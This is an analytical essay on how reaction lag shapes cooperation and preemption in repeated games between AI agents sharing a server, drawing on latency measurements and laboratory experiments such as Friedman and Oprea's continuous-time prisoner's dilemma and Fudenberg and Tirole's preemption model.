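Suppose A responds in 1 second and B in 60, and the relationship lasts one minute on average. B expects 180 points from cooperating and 64 from defecting, because A would punish it almost at once. A expects 180 from cooperating and 212 from defecting, because B's lag exceeds the 42-second limit for sustaining cooperation. If B cooperates anyway and A defects immediately, B earns nothing until it can respond and expects 22 points. B would do better to defect from the start, in which case each expects 60 points.

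B's slowness therefore hurts A as well. If B could respond within 42 seconds, A could expect 180 points instead of 60. Making A faster would not help, since B already has no reason to defect. When both agents have the same payoffs and the same r, cooperation depends on the slower agent's lag.

The agents may still reach an equilibrium that is better for both than mutual defection if B, the slower one, accepts a smaller share. Suppose A floods the server for the last 3 seconds of every 10, while B always keeps to the moderate rate. A then expects about 214 points, slightly more than the 212 from flooding continuously, so it has no reason to break the arrangement. B expects about 129, more than twice what it would get from mutual defection.

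A lag of 60 seconds does little harm in a longer relationship. If the agents share the server for an hour on average, A expects 10,800 points from cooperating and about 3,840 from defecting. But the relevant r is that of the agent considering defection. If A's owner plans to withdraw A in about 10 seconds and B doesn't know this, A will defect unless B can respond within about 7 seconds.

A company can pay for a shorter lag. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI charges twice the standard price for that model's fast mode, and 30 percent less than standard if the customer accepts an answer within two hours. An agent that waited the full two hours for each decision could sustain cooperation only in relationships averaging at least 2.9 hours. Paying for speed can be worthwhile for B even if its ordinary work isn't urgent, because a quick reply removes A's reason to defect, provided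 A knows how quickly B can respond.

### What it costs to offer cooperation

Short lags also make it easier to recover from mutual defection. Suppose both agents are flooding the server and A returns to the moderate rate to invite B to do the same. A earns S instead of P until B responds, so A loses about (P − S)τ, where τ is B's lag. With the example's payoffs, this is one point per second of lag. If B accepts, A earns 3 points a second instead of 1 for the rest of the relationship.

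When reaction is instant, the offer is free, which is what Simon and Stinchcombe's argument for full cooperation relies on. With a lag, A needs some confidence that B will accept. Suppose A withdraws the offer if B hasn't joined in after τ seconds. The offer is worth making if the probability that B accepts is at least

[(P − S)/(R − P)] × (e^(rτ) − 1).

If a relationship lasts one minute on average, the chance needed is about 2 percent for a 2-second lag, 20 percent for 20 seconds and 86 percent for 60 seconds. If it lasts an hour on average, a chance of less than 1 percent is enough even with a 60-second lag.

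Friedman and Oprea's experiment shows how quickly people recover cooperation when offering it is cheap. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation nearly always cost a player less than one cent. The software chose starting actions at random, so most pairs didn't begin with mutual cooperation. Of these pairs, 95 percent reached it at some point, in a median time of 2.89 seconds. Players took a median of 0.621 seconds to respond to a defection. When someone broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the defector later offered to resume it in 82 percent of cases, and the other player did so in another 16 percent. The pair eventually resumed cooperation in 85 percent of cases. The calculation for AI agents shows only how much payoff they would lose by forgiving, not whether they would forgive as quickly as people do.

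When lags are unequal, it matters who makes the offer. Suppose again that A responds in 1 second and B in 60, but that the relationship lasts an hour on average. If A makes the offer, it loses a point a second for a minute before B joins in. If B makes it, A can join in within a second, and B loses only one point. The slower agent is therefore better placed to make an offer that the other will accept. It also takes the greater risk, because if A ignores the offer, B may need a minute to notice and withdraw it.

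### Adding up an AI agent's lag

Only part of an AI agent's lag comes from its model. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) treats the time an agent takes as the sum of the delay before the model produces its first token, the time to generate the rest, and the time spent on tools. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a tool is any outside program the agent can use, such as a search engine.) An agent in a game also has to wait for evidence of the other player's action to reach it, and it may be busy when the evidence arrives.

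Suppose B runs on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. A starts to flood the server, and B has to notice this and flood it in return:

- **Until A's action is visible:** 2 seconds, when B's own answers begin to arrive late.
- **Until B next checks:** up to 10 seconds. Three Qwen models that *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) timed took between 6 and 7.2 steps a minute, where a step is one call to the model. An agent that checks the server at every step would therefore do so every 8 to 10 seconds.
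- **Reading and reasoning:** 5.9 seconds at the model's default "medium" setting for reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.
- **Writing the command:** 1.1 seconds for 50 tokens, at the 46 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis gives.
- **Running the command:** 1.2 seconds, the median tool delay that *SPORK* (2026) measured for agents searching and browsing the web. A command to a database could be faster or slower.

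The total is about 20 seconds. The wait for the next check would be 5 seconds on average, but an agent that knew B's schedule could defect just after a check, so the full 10 seconds is the safer figure. Changing only the reasoning effort, and the slight differences in generation speed that come with it, gives these lags:

| Reasoning effort | Reading and reasoning | Total lag | Shortest average relationship in which cooperation holds |
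|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 seconds | 17 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Medium | 5.9 seconds | 20 seconds | 29 seconds |
| High | 36.7 seconds | 51 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Extra high | 96.5 seconds | 111 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Max | 200.4 seconds | 215 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds |

Reasoning time is roughly the number of reasoning tokens divided by the generation speed, so at about 48 tokens per second, every thousand tokens adds 21 seconds to the lag. Longer reasoning also makes the model more capable. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra at 43 on its Intelligence Index at low effort and 57 at maximum effort. In a short relationship, the time an agent spends thinking carefully about whether its rival has defected may give the rival a reason to defect. Newer models may need less time, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks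 with fewer output tokens.

*Timely Machine* (2026) recommends that agents working to a deadline shorten their reasoning when it takes more time per step than their tools do, so that they can take more steps. In the game, shorter reasoning also reduces the rival's temptation to defect. B's model could also prepare its response in advance by writing a simple program that monitors response times and floods the server as soon as they rise, without consulting the model again. Most of the lag would then be the two seconds before A's action becomes visible.

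Tools can make the lag much less predictable. In *SPORK*'s measurements of web browsing, the slowest 5 percent of tool calls took 70 seconds or more. If B's command took 70 seconds, B's lag at medium effort would be 89 seconds instead of 20. A slow tool call can also delay B in noticing A's defection. In the usual cycle that *SPORK* describes, an agent reasons, calls a tool and waits for the result before it reasons again, so it can't check the server until the call returns.

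Studies disagree about which part of an agent's work takes longest, largely because they measure different tasks. In *JS²* (2026), the model's share of the total time ranged from 60 percent in one set of web searches to 99.9 percent in a set of short coding problems. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tools took 54 to 73 percent of the time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13 to 48 percent for tools and up to another 9 percent for the software connecting the model to them. A faster model would do little to speed up an agent that spends most of its time waiting for tools.

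Starting an agent also takes time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding tasks that ran for several minutes each, and starting the agent and its isolated environment took 31 to 48 percent of that time. If B runs only when an alert wakes it, its lag could therefore exceed a minute before the model has read anything.

The lag can also depend on what the rival does. *JS²* reports that as a model server gets busier, requests spend more of their time waiting in a queue. If A and B shared the server that runs their models, rather than a database, A's flood of requests would slow B's reasoning as well as its work, giving A longer to gain from defecting before B reacted.

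An action that an agent cannot reverse for a while has a similar effect. Suppose B submits its queries in batches and cannot change the rate for five minutes once a batch has started. If A floods the server just after B starts a batch, B cannot respond until the five minutes are up, even if it decides what to do within 20 seconds. Cooperation then requires the relationship to last at least 7.2 minutes on average, instead of 29 seconds. If B checks the server only when a batch finishes, most of the 20 seconds is added to the five minutes. B also risks losing more when it offers to cooperate. If it starts a batch at the moderate rate while A is flooding the server, and A ignores the offer, B can lose 300 points before it can withdraw.

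## Why cooperation can last in games with a known end

The threshold for an open-ended relationship does not apply when both database agents know that they will share the server for exactly 60 seconds. If there is any lag, neither agent can respond to what the other does within one lag of the end, so backward induction can start there. It takes three steps to work back to the start of the game if the lag is 20 seconds, and 6,000 if it is a hundredth of a second. Agents that take every gain, and know this about each other, therefore never cooperate, however short the lag.

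Most people in Friedman and Oprea's experiment cooperated until the last few seconds of a game with a known end. They did respond to incentives, since they cooperated much less when they had to wait longer to react. One explanation for both facts starts with how little an agent gains from each step of backward induction.

### The price of cooperating to the end

Roy Radner published the argument in 1986 for games played in rounds, and Friedman and Oprea adapted it to continuous time. It concerns cutoff strategies. An agent using one cooperates until a chosen time and then defects, but responds to any earlier defection by defecting too. Let B's cutoff be u, which A doesn't know, and let both agents have the lag τ.

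If A knew u, it would defect at u − τ. B could not respond before u, when it was going to defect anyway. A would earn R until u − τ, T from then until u, and P for the rest of the game. If A instead cooperates conditionally to the end, it earns R until u, S until it can respond at u + τ, and P after that. The two plans differ only between u − τ and u + τ, when A earns R and then S instead of T and then P. Cooperating to the end therefore costs A

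(T + P − R − S)τ.

The loss does not depend on u. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A loses 3 points per second of lag. If τ is 0.01, which is 0.6 seconds in a one-minute game, A loses 1.8 points. If B also cooperates to the end, A never earns S and loses only (T − R)τ, or 1.2 points.

Stopping too early can cost far more. If A stops z seconds before B would have, and z is longer than the lag, A falls short of its best reply by (R − P)(z − τ), or 2 points for every second beyond the lag. These are A's totals for the minute with a lag of 0.6 seconds:

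| B stops cooperating at | A's best reply | A cooperates to the end | A stops at second 30 | A defects from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 10 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 62.4 |
| Second 30 | 121.2 | 119.4 | 120.0 | 62.4 |
| Second 50 | 161.2 | 159.4 | 122.4 | 62.4 |
| Never | 181.2 | 180.0 | 122.4 | 62.4 |

Cooperating to the end is never A's best reply, but it scores at most 1.8 points less than the best reply. Stopping at second 30 can lose A almost 59 points, and defecting from the start can lose almost 119. An agent that is unsure when the other will stop, and can accept losing 1.8 points, can safely plan to cooperate throughout. In Radner's version the lag is one round, so an agent that does this can lose at most 3 points, whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand. That loss is a smaller share of the total in a longer game.

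*Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for "smooth" games, broadly those in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. Players who tolerate even very small losses can cooperate fully until very near the end, and the size of the loss they tolerate hardly affects how they behave in that final stretch.

A loss can look small or large depending on when the agent measures it. At second 59.4, A can still earn 1.8 points by cooperating with a B that never stops, or 3 points by defecting. The difference is less than 1 percent of A's total for the minute, but two-thirds of the 1.8 points A would earn by continuing to cooperate. Radner measured losses from the start of the game. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, propose a stricter version of ε-equilibrium that measures them when a player could deviate.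 The choice matters when players discount future payoffs, because a late loss then looks smaller from the start of the game than when it occurs.

### A formula for when cooperation stops

Radner showed that agents can cooperate to the end and lose little by it, but people usually stop a little earlier. Friedman and Oprea derived a formula for how much earlier. They assumed that each player draws a cutoff time for cooperation at random from the same distribution, and asked which cutoffs do at least as well as cooperating to the end.

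Suppose A stops at time s, before B would have. Compared with cooperating to the end, A gains (T − S)τ, because for the length of one lag it exploits B, whereas later B would have exploited A. But A also loses R − P for every unit of time between s and the moment when B would have stopped. Stopping at s is therefore worthwhile only if B's cutoff is, on average, no more than τ(T − S)/(R − P) later than s. If the cutoffs are spread evenly between some earliest time and the end of the game, the average cutoff lies halfway between them. With the length of the game set to 1, the earliest cutoff is then

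1 − 2τ(T − S)/(R − P).

Mutual cooperation ends when the first of the two players stops. The chance that neither has stopped is one half when each has a 1/√2 chance, or about 71 percent, of still cooperating. This happens when 71 percent of the time between the earliest cutoff and the end remains. The median share of the game that a pair spends in mutual cooperation is therefore

1 − √2·τ(T − S)/(R − P).

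Under this formula, the database agents could cooperate for 96 percent of a one-minute game with a lag of 0.6 seconds, and for 88 percent with a lag of two seconds. The share falls to zero at a lag of about 17 seconds, so agents with a 20-second lag would not cooperate at all. They could cooperate for 88 percent of a ten-minute game, since only the ratio of the lag to the game's length matters. In an open-ended relationship that lasts one minute on average, the same payoffs allow cooperation with a lag of up to 42 seconds. The payoff S doesn't affect that threshold, but it matters in a game with a known end because an agent that waits too long to stop cooperating is exploited.

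Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that they have not fully justified their assumptions. They consider only cutoff strategies, start every pair in mutual cooperation and give both players the same lag. They also keep only cutoffs that do at least as well as cooperating to the end, although other ε-equilibria exist. The even spread of cutoffs also matters, because if most players stop cooperating near the earliest one, a player does better by stopping even earlier, and cooperation can unravel completely.

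The players must also be willing to overlook losses of up to (T + P − R − S)τ, which grow with the lag. With the payoffs that Friedman and Oprea call Mix-a (T = 18, R = 10, P = 4, S = 0), a subject who reacts in 0.6 seconds might have to overlook a loss of 0.6 cents in a game where cooperation earns 50 cents. With a lag of 7.5 seconds, the loss could reach 7.5 cents, or 15 percent of the cooperative payoff, which is hard to consider negligible. These are upper limits, and the actual losses are often much smaller.

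### Sixty-second games in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea recruited undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, usually ten to a session. In each session the subjects played 32 one-minute games, and the software paired them at random for every game. Each subject played all four payoff sets (Easy, Mix-a, Mix-b and Hard) once in every block of four games.

The sessions differed only in how often choices took effect. In continuous sessions, subjects could switch at any time and saw the other player's switches within 50 milliseconds. In eight-stage sessions, only the last choice in each 7.5-second stage counted, and subjects saw the other player's choice when the stage ended. In one-shot sessions, only the choice at the end of the minute counted, and subjects couldn't see the other player's behaviour until then.

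Behaviour had settled down after 12 games. From then on, the median pair spent 89 percent of the time in mutual cooperation in the continuous sessions, 25 percent in the eight-stage sessions and none in the one-shot sessions. For the continuous predictions, Friedman and Oprea set τ at 0.01, because subjects took a median of 0.6 seconds to answer a defection. These are the medians for each payoff set, in percent:

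| Payoffs | Continuous, predicted | Continuous, observed | Eight stages, predicted | Eight stages, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.7 | 93.1 | 58.8 | 75.0 |
| Mix-a | 95.8 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Mix-b | 90.1 | 90.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 87.3 | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula correctly predicts that payoffs have little effect on cooperation when players react quickly and a large effect when they react slowly. With eight stages, raising P from 4 to 8 eliminates cooperation for the median pair. The formula's largest error is in the Easy games with eight stages, where subjects cooperated 16 percentage points more than predicted.

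Cooperation also lasted later into the game than the formula predicts, though this is harder to see in the table. The formula assumes that cooperation starts at once, so it also predicts when cooperation ends. For Mix-b in continuous time, the prediction is second 54, but the median pair last cooperated at second 58. With Hard payoffs, the prediction is second 52, and the observed time was between seconds 57 and 58. Subjects also lost time at the beginning because the software chose their starting actions at random. The close match for Mix-b seems to come partly from the late end and the delayed start cancelling out.

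Cooperation also varied widely between pairs, which the medians don't show. With eight stages, the largest group of pairs never cooperated, while about a third cooperated at least 75 percent of the time. Pairs in continuous play were more alike, and about two-thirds of them cooperated more than 80 percent of the time.

In a continuous game, the median pair was cooperating by the fifth second and continued until only a few seconds remained. In almost half of the cases, neither player broke off mutual cooperation. In another 30 percent, cooperation broke down once, typically between two and three seconds before the end. In a comment that Merrill Flood published in 1952, John Nash predicted similar behavior in a game of 100 rounds. He expected players to roughly follow grim trigger, but to test each other now and then and turn aggressive near the end.

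Friedman and Oprea had developed their formula after seeing these results, so they needed new data to test it. They ran three more sessions using only the Mix-a payoffs and divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 stages. Every subject played all six versions. The formula predicts no cooperation with two or four stages, and rates of 47, 72, 86 and 93 percent with 8, 15, 30 and 60 stages. Cooperation never got started with two or four stages. It then rose almost in a straight line as the stages became shorter, close to the predictions, and approached the continuous-time level with 60 stages.

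This is strong evidence that people don't play by backward induction, which predicts defection in every round whether there are two rounds or 60. It is also evidence that cooperation doesn't require literally continuous time, since one-second rounds produced nearly as much of it.

### What people learn about the end

In most earlier experiments with about ten rounds, subjects learned to defect sooner as they gained experience, as if they were working out backward induction one step at a time. Bigoni and colleagues found the opposite in nearly continuous time. In their experiment at the University of Bologna, people in groups of 24 each played 23 games, always with a new partner, and could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Each player earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, the defector gained 2 points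 a second and the cooperator lost 2.

Some games lasted exactly 60 or exactly 20 seconds. Others could end at any moment, with the same expected lengths. The averages below are percentages of time that subjects spent cooperating, with medians in brackets:

| | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5 (84.0) | 66.9 (84.8) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3 (79.2) | 52.3 (47.0) |

A known end did not reduce cooperation in the long games and was associated with more cooperation in the short ones. Bigoni and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, in which games averaging four rounds produced 35 percent cooperation with a random end and 25 percent with a known one. Continuous time may not be the only reason for the reversal. The short games in Bologna also gave subjects about 125 chances to switch, and another experiment, whose games lasted at least 22 rounds, found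 no significant difference in cooperation between known and random ends.

In the games with a known end, most pairs that reached mutual cooperation later ended it permanently. In the first six games, they ended it on average 17.7 seconds before the end of a 60-second game and 7.4 seconds before the end of a 20-second game. In the last five games, the averages were 7.1 and 3.8 seconds. Subjects also became quicker to respond to a defection, but Bigoni and colleagues found that cooperation lasted longer with experience even after they accounted for this.

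Friedman and Oprea's formula does not explain why people stopped cooperating further from the end in the long games. It predicts that the number of seconds of defection at the end depends on the payoffs and the lag, but not on the length of the game. If the subjects in Bologna reacted as fast as those in Santa Cruz, the formula predicts that the median pair would stop cooperating 3.5 seconds before the end in both the short and the long games. That is close to the average for experienced players in the short games and about half the average in the long ones.

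Experience may also explain why subjects cooperated less in short games with a random end. Some of these games ended almost immediately, so a defector could gain before the other player responded. Bigoni and colleagues calculate that always defecting against a conditional cooperator earned an average of 0.48 points a second in these games, compared with 0.14 in 20-second games with a known end. Mutual cooperation still earned more, at 1 point a second, but subjects had less clear evidence of this. In the last five games, an estimated 15 percent of them still always defected, compared with 1 to 7 percent in the other versions. A simple model in which people repeat whatever has worked well before fits the data.

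To separate the effect of short games from the effect of unpredictable ones, Bigoni and colleagues reused the durations of the short random games but announced each one in advance. Subjects began by cooperating 78 percent of the time, up from 66 percent when they didn't know the duration. Average cooperation over the whole game rose only from 52 to 57 percent, well below the 63 percent in games that always lasted 20 seconds. Short duration and unpredictability therefore both seem to reduce cooperation. After adjusting for differences between subjects, they attribute more of the gap to unpredictability.

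People can carry what they learn in continuous time over to games played in rounds. In Cheng and Zhao (2025), *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma*, subjects played both kinds of game. Those who had already played in continuous time cooperated more when they later played in rounds, while having played in rounds first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time.

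### Four players instead of two

Fast reactions are less useful in a larger group than between two players, who each know who has defected and whom a response will affect. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) gave each member of a four-person group 25 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token became 1.2 points, split equally among all four. Members earned 30 points each if everyone contributed everything, and 25 if nobody contributed. A single free rider could earn 47.5, leaving the others with 22.5 each, less than if nobody had contributed.

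In the ten-minute game, some groups could change their contributions at any time, while others made one choice per minute. Without communication, continuous time raised the average contribution by only three tokens, a difference that was at best marginally significant. The median contribution was about 16 percent of the maximum, and contributions declined over time in both versions.

Oprea and colleagues attribute the difficulty of cooperating in groups of four to coordination problems. In a two-person game, a player who briefly switches to cooperation is clearly inviting the other to join in. In a group of four, each of the others may wait for someone else to respond, and the offer benefits the player who makes it only if everyone accepts. Punishing a free rider is also difficult, because a player who stops contributing hurts the cooperators too.

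With free-form chat in continuous time, the median contribution rose to 100 percent and stayed there. When players could choose only once per minute, chat was less than half as effective at the median. Groups that could react immediately almost never broke an agreement among all four members, and when anyone strayed, the others quickly talked them into returning. Ready-made messages, such as "go left" to mean "contribute less", made no significant difference. But each version of the experiment had only five or six groups, and some behaved very differently from the rest.

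The public-goods game also had harsher payoffs than the two-person games, so it does not isolate the effect of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, came closer to isolating it. They varied the number of players in open-ended continuous-time games while holding constant the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a single player's deviation from either. Cooperation still fell as groups grew.

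### Doubts about the other player, and about the time

Radner's argument relies on players who overlook small losses. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that players who take even small losses into account may still cooperate if they aren't sure what the other player is like.

Suppose the database agents have a lag of two seconds, and B thinks that A might be a simple program that plays grim trigger until the end. If A isn't such a program, B expects it to defect from the start. B earns 180 points against the program and 58 against the defector if it cooperates conditionally, compared with 68 and 60 if it defects at once. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance that A is the program is above about 1.8 percent. A self-interested A then has a reason to imitate the program, because B will cooperate only until A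 reveals itself by defecting. Near the end, A's reputation is worth less than the gain from exploiting B, so A defects.

This explanation predicts that cooperation lasts and then drops suddenly, much as it did in the continuous games, and that there is less cooperation when T or P is higher. But Bigoni and colleagues point out that it also predicts that the final period of defection lasts the same number of seconds in short and long games, and in their experiment it did not. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and others that used rounds, cooperation declined fairly steadily, and some players still cooperated in the last round, when a self-interested player has no reputation left to protect. Friedman and Oprea note that Cooper's team found neither reputation nor altruism adequate to explain this pattern.

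Cheikbossian and colleagues propose instead that players are unsure where they are in the game. In their example, each player earns 4 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A player who means to defect in the last round is equally likely to do so one round early, on time or one round late. If the player defects early, the other retaliates, so the player earns 5 and then 1 instead of 4 and 4, a loss of 2 points. Defecting on time gains 1 point, and acting late changes nothing because the game is over. On average, trying to defect loses the player a third of a point, so both can cooperate throughout. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

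The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points instead of 4, defecting one round early loses nothing and defecting on time gains 2 points, so trying to defect is worthwhile. Cooperation would then survive only if players misjudged the time by more than two rounds. Errors that large are plausible when each round lasts a few hundredths of a second, since people find it hard to act at an exact instant. But Friedman and Oprea's subjects could see the remaining time on their screens, and many managed to defect in the last three seconds. Cheikbossian and colleagues plan a more direct test, in which experimenters randomly shift the rounds in which each player acts.

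### Programs that take every gain

People are poor models for software that computes exact best replies. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told subjects that they were playing against a computer that followed grim trigger, so the subjects had no doubt about their opponent and no reason to be kind to it. Only 1 to 3 percent of them played exactly as rational choice theory predicts in every game. A program could do so every time, and it would not ignore a difference of 1.2 points unless its developers had designed it to.

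How much cooperation this destroys depends on the rival strategy each program is designed to answer. If the lag is 0.6 seconds and B has always cooperated to the end, A's best reply is to defect at second 59.4, so the two still cooperate for 99 percent of the game. If B's developers then compute the best reply to A, B defects at second 58.8. Each further update makes the first defection one lag earlier, so eliminating cooperation would take 100 updates in all, or three with a lag of 20 seconds. But if both programs carry out full backward induction in advance, each treating it as certain that the other does the same, they defect from the start with either lag.

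Agents with different lags can also lose different amounts by cooperating to the end. Agent A can lose up to (T − R) times B's lag plus (P − S) times its own. If A responds in one second and B in ten, A can lose 21 points and B 12. The faster agent therefore needs a greater tolerance for loss, and using a single lag in Friedman and Oprea's formula would hide this difference.

Reputation can sustain cooperation only if an agent is unsure what strategy the other follows, and software can remove that doubt. If both agents run the same published program, and it always computes exact best replies, neither can pass for a simple grim trigger player. If their owners keep the code private, B may well assign a 2 percent chance to A being such a player. Programs are also less likely to be uncertain about the time, since they can read accurate clocks. Cheikbossian and colleagues note that their result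 fails if one of the players is perfectly informed.

However, an accurate clock does not tell an agent when its rival will leave. *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) proves that cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium even if both players almost certainly know the exact number of rounds, as long as this falls slightly short of common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even if the two deadlines are so strongly correlated that each player can nearly work out the other's. Two companies could therefore give their agents a reason to cooperate by not announcing when each will shut its agent down.

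*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that agents need time to compute and that the game lasts for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of rounds. These assumptions are enough to create cooperative equilibria, even though the game has a definite end.

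## Races to move first

An agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma can return to cooperation later, and the other agent can keep punishing it until the game ends. In other conflicts, each party can move only once. A company can't undo a product launch, for example, and its rival can respond only by launching too. Game theorists call it preemption when a player in such a game moves earlier than would be best for both in order to move first.

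*Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) studies two firms that each choose when to enter a market. A firm can enter only once, cannot reverse the decision and knows that its rival will see its entry immediately. By waiting, it can enter with a better product or at a lower cost. By entering first, it may win customers who stay. An early entrant gains little if its rival follows right away, so the threat of being followed can deter early entry. This threat works without any promise to punish, but only if following promptly is the rival's best reply.

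### How competition uses up the gain from leading

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyse firms that can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. For each time t, they compare the payoff of a leader that adopts at t with the payoff of the follower, which then picks its own best date.

Suppose A and B can each launch a service in a new market that lasts 20 months. An agent earns nothing before it launches, 5 points a month while it is alone in the market, and 2 points a month once both have launched. Launching in month t costs (12 − t)²/2 points, so the cost falls from 72 points at the start to zero in month 12.

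If A launches early, B will earn 2 points a month from whenever it launches. B should wait as long as another month's delay saves it more than 2 points, which is until month 10. It then earns 20 points, pays 2 and ends up with 18. A's payoff depends on when it launched:

| A launches in month | A's payoff (leader) | B's payoff (follower) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
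| 6 | 22 | 18 |
| 7 | 22.5 | 18 |
| 8 | 22 | 18 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 |

A would like to launch in month 7. But B could then get almost 22.5 points instead of 18 by launching just before A. Expecting this, A would launch slightly earlier, and so on back to month 4, when leading and following are both worth 18. Before month 4, each agent would rather let the other go first. One agent therefore launches in month 4 and the other in month 10. Compared with launching in month 7, the leader takes in another 15 points of revenue but pays 19.5 more for the launch, so leading is worth no more than following. Customers benefit because they get the service three months sooner. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of preemption equalizes payoffs between two firms, but not generally among larger groups.

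Reacting faster would not help these agents, because B's best reply is to wait until month 10 even if it sees A's launch instantly. A's lead lasts six months either way. Binding commitments would help. If A had committed to launching in month 7 and B in month 10, B could get at most 13.5 points by launching before A, because A would still launch in month 7. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, points out that firms make such commitments in an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a firm that loses the race can postpone its own launch, which makes racing worthwhile.

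The model must also determine which agent goes first. If both launched in month 4, each would spend 32 points to earn 32. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms choose at random, as if they played an endless series of rounds within a single instant. Steg shows that when the game is played in ordinary rounds, on any grid of dates, it has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. As the grid gets finer, the outcome approaches the one that Fudenberg and Tirole proposed. Each agent leads with probability one half, and the chance that both launch in month 4 shrinks to zero.

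Collisions become likely if the agents have somehow waited too long. In the limit, each agent launches at each date with probability (L − F)/(L − M), where L, F and M are the payoffs for leading, following and launching together. In month 7 these are 22.5, 18 and 13.5, so the probability is one half. When someone launches, an agent is equally likely to lead, follow or collide, and it earns 18 points on average, the same as a follower. On grids, Steg also finds equilibria in which the firms take turns being the one to move.

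Agents can avoid the race if leading is not very profitable. Suppose each agent earns 1 point a month until someone launches. After that, an agent that hasn't launched earns nothing, and a sole seller earns 3.5 points a month. If the agents try to preempt each other, the first launch comes in month 7 and each earns 25 points. If both wait and launch together in month 11, each earns 28.5. An agent that launches alone can earn at most 28.1, by launching halfway between months 9 and 10. From month 10 onwards, the other would follow immediately, so launching first would gain no lead. Waiting for month 11 is therefore an equilibrium in continuous time.

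Late joint adoption is not an equilibrium on a grid of dates. If the agents can launch once a day, one of them can launch the day before the agreed date and have the market to itself for a day. It gains only 0.05 points, but under exact backward induction, such gains lead back to the early race. Steg notes that late joint adoption is still a limit of ε-equilibria, in which players ignore small gains. As in the prisoner's dilemma with a known end, the outcome depends on whether the agents would deviate for a gain as small as 0.05 points.

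### An entry game in which the rival follows at once

Calford and Oprea chose a game in which the second player always wants to enter as soon as possible, so reaction speed matters throughout. Two firms each pick a time t between 0 and 1. Staying in the market longer costs more, and if both enter at t, each earns

Π_D(1 − t)/2 − c(1 − t)².

Π_D sets the income from sharing the market, and c sets the cost. Entering later reduces both, and the payoff is highest when the last bit of delay saves exactly as much as it gives up, which means 2c(1 − t) = Π_D/2. The best joint entry time is therefore

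t* = 1 − Π_D/(4c).

The experiment's main payoffs set Π_D to 2.4 and c to 1, so t* is 0.4, or second 24 of a 60-second game. Subjects earned 36 points each if both entered then and 20 each if both entered at the start.

A firm that enters before its rival earns more than it would by entering together with it, and a firm that enters later than its rival earns less. Suppose B enters at t and A enters a time δ earlier. Compared with joint entry at t, A gains

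δ[(1 + (1 − t)/2)Π_F − c(2 − 2t + δ)],

where Π_F sets the reward for being alone in the market. With Π_F at 4, this simplifies to δ(4 − δ), whatever t is. Entering half a second early in a 60-second game gains 3.3 points, and entering four seconds early gains 26.

Suppose the firms can enter only every four seconds and both plan to enter at second 24. A gains 26 points by entering at second 20, because B cannot respond before second 24. B then has the same reason to plan for second 16, and so on back to the start. In any plan with later entry, a firm that would enter last, or at the same time as the other, does better by entering one interval before the other. Immediate entry is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however short the interval is.

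In perfectly continuous time, if A enters at second 20, B can respond by also entering at second 20. Both then earn less than if they had entered together at second 24, so A has no reason to enter early. The same threat supports joint entry at any time up to t*. It does not support a later time, because A could enter at t*, B would follow, and both would be better off.

Simon and Stinchcombe's method of deleting weakly dominated strategies selects t* from this range. Following a rival at once is never worse than following it late, which eliminates slow replies. Among the remaining plans, waiting until t* is never worse than planning to enter sooner. If the rival enters first, both plans lead to the same immediate reply, and if the rival is willing to wait, waiting earns more.

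Any lag brings the unravelling back. If B needs half a second to respond, A can enter at second 23.5 and B will arrive no sooner than it had planned. B can then aim for second 23, and 48 such steps lead back to the start. In exact equilibrium, the firms therefore enter immediately, whether the lag is a millisecond or ten seconds. If they ignore gains of up to ε, any entry time up to t* can be an equilibrium, provided that the gain from jumping ahead by one lag, δ(4 − δ), is no more than ε. With these payoffs, this gain doesn't change as the game goes on, so a lag short enough to let the firms wait a few seconds is also short enough to let them wait until t*.

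### Freezing the clock in the laboratory

To test these predictions, Calford and Oprea froze the game clock after the first entry, so the other subject could reply with no lag. The freeze lasted five seconds, about ten times the median reaction time. Many tests of language-model agents likewise stop the clock while the models compute.

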